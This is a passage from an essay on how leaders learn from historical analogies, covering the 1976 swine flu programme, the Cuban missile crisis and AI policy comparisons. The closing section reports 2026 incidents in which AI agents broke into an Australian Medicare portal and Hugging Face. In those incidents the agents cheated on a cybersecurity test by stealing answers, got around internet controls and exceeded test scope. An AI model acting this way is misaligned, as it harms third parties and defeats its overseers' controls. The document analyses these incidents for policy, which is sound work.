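Trials that spring showed that a single dose worked poorly in children. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress passed a law protecting the manufacturers from claims. Vaccinations began in October and reached 45 million people in ten weeks. By then doctors were finding vaccinated people with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and sometimes death. The CDC later put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 extra cases in total. Federal officials stopped the programme on 16 December, and the pandemic never came.

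### What would the steps have shown?

An official who sorted the evidence in March 1976 might have produced a table like this.

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| The virus had passed between people at Fort Dix | Whether it would spread elsewhere | One dose would protect everybody, including children |
| Most people under 50 had no immunity to it | How severe it would be | Manufacturers could get insurance as usual |
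| Manufacturers could make vaccine before winter if they started soon | Why it had disappeared from the fort | Vaccination had to begin before another outbreak |

The assumptions about children and insurance had both proved wrong by the end of June. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that Sencer should have spelled out such assumptions so that others could weigh them before the decision and check them afterwards.

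The comparison with 1918 had some basis, since the viruses were related and young adults, who had died in unusual numbers in 1918, again lacked protection. But doctors now had antibiotics, the virus had been mild when last seen in the 1920s, and the new strain had not spread beyond the fort. Lewis's death was also weak evidence of severity, because he had been marching while ill.

Both sides cited the timing of the 1918 pandemic. Alexander noted that a milder first wave had given several months' warning of the severe one. Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the programme for him, point out that the disease had appeared at an army camp in the spring of 1918 but spread widely only in late summer, so a quiet spring in 1976 proved little. Both points are fair, and one pandemic could not show which mattered more.

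Sencer and Millar also write that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 and that someone on the secretary's staff raised it with the White House. But Sencer's own memorandum listed the 1918 virus and its 450,000 American deaths second among its facts.

A timeline would have shown Ford that the egg supply required a quick decision about making the vaccine, but that he did not have to decide in March whether to use it. Stating the odds would also have helped him, but Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of refusing to put a number on the risk. The advisers' private estimates went no higher than 20 per cent, and even at that figure the most likely result was a huge vaccination campaign against a disease that nobody was catching. People would then notice every illness that followed an injection and have no epidemic to weigh it against.

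Alexander later answered the question himself in a letter to Sencer, recommending holding back if there were no significant outbreaks by September. *Field Trials*, another of Neustadt and Fineberg's chapters, reprints part of the letter. In June Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, made a similar case. He wanted to train local volunteers who could immunise a whole area within a day or two of an alarm.

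Sencer had a serious argument against waiting. The vaccine took about two weeks to work, while influenza could cross the country by air in days. His staff thought most vaccination programmes would need two to three months even if all went well. At the pace the campaign achieved, vaccinating 200 million people would have taken about 44 weeks. Fear of a pandemic would have brought in more patients and volunteers. One state commissioner said he could have vaccinated his state in six weeks, but nobody knew whether the whole country could have done the same. Waiting was therefore also a gamble, and it looks wiser now because no pandemic came.

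The better criticism of Sencer is that he never said what evidence would make him stop. He might have told Alexander that no trigger would leave enough time, and the advisers could then have argued about whether he was right. Ford had also announced the programme without conditions, so in July and August he had no agreed reason to change course as long as Cooper told him that a pandemic was still possible.

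### "Pearl Harbor in reverse"

Neustadt and May open their book with a success story, ExComm's handling of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. They credit Kennedy's advisers with using few analogies and examining the ones they used, especially the comparison between an American air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

*Pearl Harbor In Reverse* (Tierney, 2007) traces this analogy through the White House tapes. On the first day, ExComm broadly favoured a surprise strike. That evening Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, said the idea of "comin' in there on Pearl Harbor" frightened him because of what might follow: "This isn't the end; this is the beginning." The next day his superior, John McCone, warned Kennedy on moral grounds against having to live with a "Pearl Harbor indictment". On 18 October George Ball told ExComm that striking without warning was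 conduct to expect of the Soviet Union, not the United States.

Kennedy had been objecting to a warning, but after Ball spoke he favoured giving one. When General Maxwell Taylor suggested attacking on a Sunday, the same day of the week as the Pearl Harbor attack, Kennedy answered that Sunday had "historic disadvantages". Robert Kennedy, who had wanted to invade Cuba, said that Ball had "a hell of a good point".

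Ruling out surprise made any air strike less attractive. A warning would give the Soviets time to hide missiles and the Cubans time to prepare their air defences, so the attack would have to be larger and might still miss some missiles. This strengthened the case for a blockade. Tierney concludes that the analogy was enough to eliminate the surprise strike, but finds it harder to show that Kennedy would have chosen a surprise strike without the analogy. McNamara had also told Kennedy that the United States could probably keep track of the missiles after a warning, which removed one of Kennedy's objections to a warning.

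Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, called the comparison between a US strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor "silly". Japan had attacked without provocation, thousands of miles from its shores, while the Soviets had secretly put missiles 90 miles from the American coast. Neustadt and May think his list of differences helped his opponents, because it left one important similarity, that both were sneak attacks. Robert Kennedy replied that such an attack was not in American traditions, and Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, changed his mind.

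Neustadt and May's account makes the discussion look more careful than it was. They had recordings of only the first meetings and relied on memoranda and memoirs for the rest. Tierney, who had the later tapes, found that nobody openly questioned the analogy in ExComm's meetings, and that Acheson raised his objection with Kennedy separately. Neustadt and May found no mention of the lessons of the 1930s in ExComm's records, but the tapes show General Curtis LeMay comparing the blockade to Munich when the military chiefs met Kennedy on 19 October.

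Tierney considers Kennedy's policy wise but the analogy to Pearl Harbor superficial. Japan had attacked to start a wider war and build an empire, while Kennedy wanted to remove particular weapons. A surprise strike would have looked like Pearl Harbor, with aircraft coming in from the sea. The 1961 Bay of Pigs landing was also a surprise attack, carried out by Cuban exiles with American backing, but it looked less like Pearl Harbor and had not raised the same concern.

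I think this is right about the moral comparison but unfair to Carter's version. Japan's raid succeeded as a military operation but started a war that Japan could not win. An American strike might likewise have destroyed its targets and led to something worse. This comparison is about causes and results, so it would hold even if Kennedy had been fully justified in attacking.

The comparison with 1914 was also an argument about consequences. Tierney reports that the Kennedy brothers discussed it towards the end of the crisis, when an air strike was again a possibility. That discussion came too late to explain why Kennedy rejected a surprise attack in the first week, although Barbara Tuchman's flawed account of 1914 may already have made him more careful.

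Apart from Carter's, ExComm's analogies were not much sounder than others in this literature. They helped mostly because they favoured delay when Kennedy knew too little about the Soviet forces in Cuba. In 1976, the same preference for safety favoured vaccinating everyone, because that seemed to avoid the worst case. In both cases, it was more useful to ask which choice officials could still change later. Kennedy could bomb Cuba after a blockade but could not undo a strike, and Ford could use stored vaccine after an outbreak but could not reverse an injection.

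Neustadt and May count the Cuban missile crisis as a success because the Soviets withdrew the missiles, there was no nuclear war, and the participants and most journalists saw it that way. Judging it this way invites outcome bias. According to Morgan, historians now see the crisis as a dangerous draw that owed something to luck. Neustadt and May acknowledge that Moscow may have made the only decisions that mattered.

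### Does the training work?

There is little direct evidence on whether leaders can be taught to use history better. Neustadt and May surveyed former students, who said that the most useful technique was tracing the history of organisations to understand how they were likely to behave. Students may find a technique useful without making better decisions with it. A good way to test the training would be to give it to some officials and not others, present both groups with the same unfamiliar crises, and have judges who did not know who was trained rate their reasoning. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind.

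The idea has spread anyway. Harvard's Belfer Center runs an Applied History Project based on *Thinking in Time* and describes a fast-growing network of similar programmes elsewhere. In *How to Learn Lessons from History*, Garfinkle (2001) recommends the related discipline of separating facts from non-facts and correlation from cause. He says it "will improve one's score", but he argues from examples and does not measure the improvement.

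Some experiments indirectly support the idea that listing what is known about the present case might weaken a misleading comparison. In the Iran studies by Ghilani and colleagues, historical lessons had more effect on people who knew relatively little about the dispute. However, a list made in an afternoon may not have the same effect as long familiarity.

In a lecture, the historian Niall Ferguson (2018) compared how two groups of officials in the same administration used history. One group responded to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and the other to the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers on 15 September 2008. The article version of the lecture is *Applying History in Real Time* (2022).

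On the night of the September 11 attacks, George W. Bush wrote in his diary that they were the Pearl Harbor of the 21st century. He also drew a more careful lesson from the 1940s, resolving that Muslim Americans should not suffer the discrimination that Japanese Americans had. His defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, thought the United States could have won in Vietnam by making its local allies do more from the start, so he was keen to rely on Afghan forces against the Taliban. Ferguson admires many of Bush's early decisions, but thinks officials too quickly accepted the idea that the attacks were an opportunity to reorder the Middle East. That idea helped lead to the invasion of Iraq.

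The committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, made the main decisions in 2008. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, was an expert on the Great Depression, yet nobody on the committee mentioned the Depression until 7 October, three weeks after Lehman failed. In September the committee's staff still forecast a gradual pickup in growth. On 29 October Bernanke told his colleagues that one lesson of the 1930s and of Japan's long slump was that "passivity is not a good answer". Timothy Geithner, who headed the New York branch, argued that the Fed would find it easier to correct doing too much than doing too little. By the end of the year most members were willing to try almost anything that might prevent a second Depression.

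Ferguson thinks the Fed handled its crisis better, and that both groups would have gained from testing analogies as Neustadt and May recommend. Neither group did, so comparing them cannot show that the method works. The two tasks also differed, because central bankers had studied many earlier panics, and the 1930s resembled 2008 in their causes as well as on the surface. Precedent did not always help in finance, either. Most senior people at Lehman expected a rescue because the government had helped Bear Stearns, another investment bank, in March 2008, but that rescue had made another one politically harder.

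### Is there time for lists?

An experienced diplomat told Neustadt and May that senior officials were too busy to use their method. Officials could not read what they already received, and would glance at papers in the car "or just wing it". Neustadt and May agreed that attention was scarce. Kennedy and his main advisers never gave the Bay of Pigs plan more than 45 minutes at a time. But Neustadt and May replied that officials already use history every day and send aides to look up past cases, so using the method means doing the same work more systematically. They wrote their book mainly as a manual for those aides.

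An aide can list likenesses and differences in an afternoon, so the method answers the concern about time. But the list may not be honest, and nobody may act on it. Ball's list of differences between Korea and Vietnam persuaded nobody, and McGeorge Bundy's list of differences between the French and American positions in Vietnam supported the policy he already favoured. To get more from the method, a leader has to ask someone to apply it to his own preferred comparison, ideally someone who disagrees with him.

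Lack of time does not explain what happened in Atlanta either. The meeting where Alexander asked his question ran into the afternoon, and the first injections were more than six months away.

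## How well do the past events compared with AI fit it?

In November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI and federal data. The order, as quoted in Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*, used the phrase "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. An OpenAI executive later suggested borrowing an idea from the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis. A year after the order, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, compared the disaster he expected from AI to the Chernobyl reactor accident. The three comparisons support different policies, so together they give little guidance on whether to race, regulate or negotiate.

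### Who compared AI with what

The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reports that Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, had already called the AI race "the second Manhattan project" in a 2025 post on X. When his department announced the Genesis Mission, Wright cited both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI* finds it telling that Trump chose a bomb programme as his comparison, rather than Apollo or the Human Genome Project. In January 2025, the technology investor Marc Andreessen had made another Cold War comparison, calling a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment".

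Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses different precedents for different questions. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares today's AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and calls for rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. He thinks the strongest systems may soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". On relations between countries, he compares AI to nuclear weapons and concludes that democracies should form a coalition that shares advanced chips and denies them to adversaries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he adds a precedent from banking to support putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, since bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

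Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI might turn out like the Renaissance or like a disruptive Industrial Revolution (IT之家, *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that he called for global standards.

All of these people were arguing in public for policies they wanted. By the test Khong applied to Vietnam, their remarks are much better evidence of which precedents they expected to persuade people than of how they reached their own views.

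The table compares AI with the three events that point most clearly to different policies.

| | Manhattan Project | Cuban Missile Crisis | Chernobyl | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy it usually supports | Racing | Agreement between rivals | Safety regulation | |
| Who controls the technology | One government | Two governments | One government | Mostly private companies |
| How visible the danger is | Secret until the bomb was used | Aircraft could photograph the missiles | Detectors abroad picked up the radiation | Outsiders depend heavily on what companies report |
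| Can others tell intent from accident? | Yes | Often not | Yes | Often not |
| Harm before or after the rules? | Before | A near miss came before the hotline | After, since reactors already had safety rules | A few disclosure laws came before any disaster |

### The race for the bomb

As in the AI race, leaders of the Manhattan Project feared that a hostile power would get there first, and they expected the technology to bring a large military advantage. But the bomb was a single product that either worked or did not, while nobody has agreed what would count as finishing the AI race. Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *How 2026 AI race compares to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins", and explains that this left no chance of a truce with China. That view assumes that the race has a point at which somebody has won.

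The Genesis Mission itself is an odd match for the comparison. An article in China-US Focus rejects the comparison and describes the programme as a way for government to pay for slow basic research that private companies avoid.

Germany had also dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb. By late 1944, investigators following the Allied armies had found that it was nowhere near having one. The American work continued, although the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. People can therefore cite the Manhattan Project as a reason to check whether a race is real. But China is a more serious competitor in AI than Germany was in nuclear weapons, so this comparison understates the competition. Sputnik is a closer warning, because the Soviets really had launched a satellite, but many Americans wrongly inferred a "missile gap" from it.

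It is harder to say what winning would bring. Amodei suggests that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War. But the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and Stalin still blockaded West Berlin during that time. One can reply that America had few bombs in 1948, and that a lead in AI might grow by itself if AI systems build better AI systems. The argument for racing depends heavily on whether that reply is right, and the history of the bomb contains almost no evidence about it, because nuclear weapons cannot design better ones.

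### Three versions of Cuba

Just before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026, Axios reported talk of a "red phone" in case AI got out of control. Gazete Oksijen's *Axios yazdı* (2026) repeats the story and compares the idea to the time of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Chinese state television report *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026) quotes Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, as saying his side had discussed such a mechanism. At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

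The original hotline, a teleprinter link between Moscow and Washington, opened in August 1963. Nina Khrushcheva, a member of the Soviet leader's family, told the programme that the need for faster communication was among the most important lessons of the crisis. Max Kennedy preferred the last lesson in his father Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, the book from which Sorensen cut the missile trade. That lesson was to put oneself in the other country's place.

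Which lesson someone draws from Cuba depends on which version of the crisis they believe.

| What the person believes about 1962 | Lesson | What it would recommend for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev gave way to pressure | Stand firm and offer nothing | Tighten controls on chips and wait for China to accept American terms |
| Kennedy secretly traded missiles | Give the rival something to take home | Offer a concession, perhaps on chips, in return for limits that both sides can check |
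| Both leaders were losing control and could not talk quickly | Improve communication | Set up a hotline for incidents |

The documents support the second and third versions better than the first, though pressure did help. A hotline is much easier to agree on than a trade, since neither side has to give anything up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the new channel and wants coordination with China, but also wants to keep export controls on chips. He does not cite Cuba, but if he did, he would be using the third version of its lesson without the second.

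Hinton made the general case for agreement on the same programme. He said that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war even at the height of the Cold War in the 1950s, and that no country today wants AI to take over. The shared interest in avoiding disaster is a real similarity, but he overstates how much the two countries cooperated in the 1950s. Khrushchev rejected the Open Skies proposal in 1955, and the hotline and the test ban came only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

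The historian Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that both superpowers used Cold War arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. They feared such challenges could make war between them more likely. If the same holds for AI, the United States and China might find it easier to agree on keeping dangerous models away from everyone else than on limiting their own.

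The comparison with Cuba is weakest on verification. A U-2 spy plane could photograph a launch site, but a company can train a powerful model in a data centre that looks like thousands of others, or on rented computers, as *What If Anthropic Is Right* points out. Kennedy and Khrushchev could also order their own missiles home, whereas Trump and Xi would have to make private companies comply with any agreement.

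More basically, a hotline helps only if someone knows there is something to report. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal. A direct line between heads of government would have gone unused all summer because, according to 陈, the company noticed only in August and told the Australians on 10 September.

The comparison does hold on the difficulty of judging an adversary's intent. When Soviet officers shot down a U-2 over Cuba without permission, Kennedy had to guess what the attack meant. The Chinese programme also relays a CNN report that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material, but an officer caught the mistake in time. If they had boarded, the ship's government could hardly have guessed that a chatbot was the reason. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started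 a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complains that the technology world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice the real danger of a catastrophe between nuclear powers.

### Chernobyl and the rules that already existed

Hinton compared a future AI disaster to Chernobyl in a Guardian interview. InternetUA's *«На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль»* (2026) reports that he expected such a disaster in late 2026 or in 2027 and thought it might finally make people pay attention. His examples were a cyberattack that stops power stations and a week-long shutdown of the financial sector. Landymore's *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (2026) gives an account in English. American and Chinese computer scientists had issued a similar warning in July. *Znanstvenike skrbi, da se bo ponovil Černobil* reports that they blamed the danger on almost unrestrained development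 without adequate safeguards.

Hinton was talking about the scale of the harm and the shock, and the comparison is reasonable for that purpose, but it needs more care as a guide to policy. An attack on the power grid would usually be deliberate, whereas the reactor explosion was an accident. Engineers can restart a grid, but they cannot remove fallout from a forest. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days after the explosion, before the Soviet government had announced anything, whereas stolen or runaway software might leave no such trace.

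Chernobyl is usually cited to argue that AI needs rules before it has a similar disaster, but the accident is better evidence for independent inspectors and for passing on bad news. The Soviet Union already had reactor safety rules in 1986, and its inspectorate was too weak to stop an unsafe design. Tests at another plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase a reactor's power, yet nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl. Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies could learn a lot from the nuclear industry. Independent inspection and passing on bad news seem the most useful things to learn, and they fit Amodei's proposals for outside testing and prompt reporting of incidents.

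Governments drew other conclusions from Chernobyl at the time. Within five months they adopted a convention that requires states to notify each other of nuclear accidents, which is close to the purpose of the "red phone". Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy closed its reactors. A person who thinks Italy overreacted could cite Chernobyl as a warning against strict AI regulation.

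### Research on comparisons for AI

Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, has studied these comparisons most thoroughly. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, describes five stages at which an analogy can affect policy:

1. what developers build
2. what academics study
3. which problems reach the political agenda
4. the terms in which policymakers argue
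5. how legislators and courts respond.

Khong asked how an analogy affects one leader's thinking, whereas Maas traces its effects across a whole political system. In Maas's account, an analogy could therefore matter even if no president ever believed it.

Maas also collected 55 analogies. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) explains that he sorted them by the aspect of AI they emphasise, such as how it works or what it might do to society. Two of his examples, "critical strategic asset" and "generally enabling technology", appear in The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*. Neither is wrong, but an official who uses the first term will probably think of export controls before product safety. Maas recommends choosing such terms deliberately. His study reviews other people's work, so it does not measure how much any one comparison changes a decision.

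Experiments have come closer to measuring this for the public, though they mostly test wording rather than historical events. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) summarises survey research in which people supported regulation more once they knew of specific risks, such as misuse in surveillance. Support also depended on how the regulation was framed. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey of people's views before and after they read a packet of articles. Some packets described AI systems in human terms and others did not. The researchers also included a "Doomsday" packet, which stressed severe risks to society, to check whether one reading session could shift opinions at all.

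The same design could test the effect of historical precedents. One group could read about AI with a reference to Chernobyl, another with a reference to the Manhattan Project, and a third with no historical reference, and all three would then rate the same bill. For now, the best guide is research on foreign policy, where Ghilani and colleagues found that historical lessons had more effect on people who knew little about the dispute. Many legislators know little about frontier AI, so comparisons might influence them more than they influence specialists.

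### If no precedent fits

There is a good case against using any of these events. No earlier weapon or reactor could act without someone operating it, and nobody could copy one within hours. AI is also developing faster than the institutions that people propose to imitate did. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites Anthropic's admission that nuclear inspection regimes "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust". Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asks whether very capable AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive power to more people. If it mainly spread destructive power, a crisis between two superpowers would be a poor model.

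Even people who accept a nuclear comparison disagree about what it implies. Amodei concludes that democracies should lead. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, from the Toda Peace Institute, argues in response that a danger on that scale requires verification through the United Nations, and draws on decades of arms control to design it.

But leaders will use a precedent anyway. Trump already has, and a president with an hour for the subject is unlikely to spend it building a theory of AI from scratch. Telling him that AI is unprecedented also gives him neither the forecast nor the course of action he wanted from the comparison.

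I think it is more useful to borrow one mechanism at a time. The objection about decades, for example, applies to inspections but not to the hotline, which opened ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Amodei's comparison with banking is narrow enough to check in the same way. American supervisors had staff inside Citigroup before the 2008 financial crisis, and the bank still needed a government rescue. Anyone who wants to put evaluators inside AI companies can ask what those supervisors saw, whom they told, and whether they had the power to stop anything.

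## Will political leaders overlearn or underlearn from early AI incidents?

By late 2026, political leaders could draw lessons from incidents involving AI itself, as well as from comparisons with reactors and missiles. In the best-known incidents, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself) broke into a computer system that nobody had asked it to enter. Each incident caused little known harm, so leaders have to judge them mostly by what they suggest about later ones.

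### What happened in 2026

In June 2026 OpenAI assigned research on medical spending to an internal agent that ran without the safeguards the company puts on its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent tried to get unpublished data from a national health institute and failed. Early on 19 June it broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information.

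OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent, about 92 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell Australia. The last nine were the Australian government's own delay.

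OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and explained that its models had accessed the sites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. A few days later, OpenAI disclosed a breach of another Australian agency, according to *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026).

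The second incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an automated agent had broken into some of its systems, but it did not know which model was behind the agent. On 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agent was its own. The agent had been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test by stealing the answers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

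In its technical report, OpenAI described the intrusion as an unintended by-product of its models' attempts to solve the test. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. There had been warnings in May, when OpenAI's agents used an internal system in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July, when they compromised that system and caused an outage.

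Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (2026). He calls the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

Soon afterwards, on 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the company found only in August because its first search had missed some records. In all four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner had left it connected.

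Anthropic blamed more than the misconfiguration. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also cites weak operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, support that second explanation. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and no misconfiguration was involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

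### How governments responded

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, announced the Medicare breach in New York in September, after telephoning Sam Altman. He told reporters that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the incident "a warning about the technology being developed without safeguards". He also said the data was not particularly sensitive and compared the portal's security to a fence that was not very high. Albanese also used the breach in a speech to the United Nations (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

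On 10 November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that breach safety and security rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents rapidly. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its own officials, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". He was comparing an AI agent to a gun, which puts the responsibility on whoever was holding it.

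The European Commission already had a law to apply, the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to these tests. If they are right, the EU regulated AI products before most other governments did but left out the testing in which these incidents happened.

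The Trump administration responded most directly through diplomacy. At the September summit with China, it agreed to the channel for AI incidents and to a wider dialogue. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. At home the administration was less receptive. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing that month, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Sacks may be right that big companies can use regulation to keep out smaller ones, but that objection does not depend on what happened in Australia or at Hugging Face, so neither incident could refute it.

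### Why leaders may learn too little

The most obvious reason leaders might underlearn from the breach is that it did little harm. When Albanese announced the new regulator, he said the direct implications of the breach "were minor", though he added that there might be more serious ones elsewhere. People tend to judge a decision by its result, and the result of OpenAI's decision to run an agent without the usual safeguards was mild. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, but the same agent, blocked in the same way, might have turned to a system that held more sensitive data.

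Leaders can also take a near miss as proof that the defences work. In November Marles told Australians that the officials' review showed "really good cybersecurity protections" and that they should have "an enormous sense of confidence" in them. But the agencies he was praising had not detected the breach and learned of it only from the company responsible. In Dillon's terms, Marles treated the incident as a vulnerable near miss in September and as a resilient one in November. His private view may not have changed, though, since his job also required him to reassure people.

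Politicians can also use the numbers to justify complacency. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs that its models had reached the internet, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Most of the records came from work in which a model had no occasion to break into anything, which helps explain why the rate of four in 481 million looks negligible. In the British tests, where the model had a hard hacking problem and a live connection, it overstepped in about one run in five. Neither figure measures the risk from ordinary use, but a politician could quote the first for reassurance or the second for alarm.

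Late disclosure takes away most of what makes an event memorable. Cohen thinks leaders learn caution from fear and from the sense that their own choices matter, and Albanese had no occasion to feel either. By the time his office heard of the breach, the agent had been out of the portal for three months and OpenAI had already shared the vulnerability it found. Unlike a president who learns of a missile site, he had nothing to decide that night and only had to issue a statement.

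Few politicians have worked on AI, so they know such incidents only through briefings and depend on others for the basic facts. Errors are easy to make when the only people who saw an incident work for somebody else. ABC News reported that Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, but documents later tabled in parliament put it on 19 June.

Existing beliefs can also keep leaders from learning from an incident. Someone who thinks that whoever wins the AI race wins everything will see a breached statistics website as a small harm worth accepting to stay ahead of China. He may even see it as a reason to race, since it shows how capable American agents have become. Jervis would expect this, since a harmless break-in is very ambiguous and people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe.

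### Why leaders may learn too much

Leaders could also draw too much from the same events, most simply by writing rules for the last incident. Within days of Albanese's announcement, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new laws might make AI companies report security breaches. Slow reporting was the part of the story that had most embarrassed the government. Faster reporting would have helped, but it would not have stopped the agent from breaking into the portal.

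Leaders can also come to judge all the risks of AI by one vivid failure. "An AI hacked Medicare" is much more alarming than "an AI got behind a statistics website", though both are true. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) calls the breach significant because most Australians deal with the agency, even though the agents did not reach anyone's medical records. That explains why the breach worried people, but not how dangerous it was. Australians will easily remember it, but they have no similar example of a model giving slightly wrong medical advice to a great many patients, which could do more harm.

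People were already applying the lesson to matters that had little to do with the breach. The Straits Times reported that the incident had increased scrutiny of data centre approvals. Refusing planning permission for a building in Sydney would not have stopped OpenAI's agent, which reached the portal over the internet, though there are other good reasons to debate data centres, such as their use of power and water.

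The most harmful overlearning may still be ahead. If an AI system shuts down a power grid, leaders who had ignored smaller incidents would face an angry public with no tested rules to offer. They might then ban that kind of system, useful or not. Early underlearning would lead to later overlearning, because a government that has assured everybody of its defences has to do more to regain trust when they fail. This is a forecast, but nuclear power provides some relevant evidence, since governments had to respond to one accident that harmed almost nobody and another that did great harm.

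### What governments did after nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. About half the reactor core melted as a result, but very little radiation escaped.

In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the cooling water, but the reactor was running at low power and came to no harm. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memoranda asking for clearer instructions to operators, but the company had not sent any by the time of the accident. OpenAI's agents also showed warning signs in May and early July, and the people in charge again did not act in time. In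 both cases, the first event looked like a fault that somebody had fixed.

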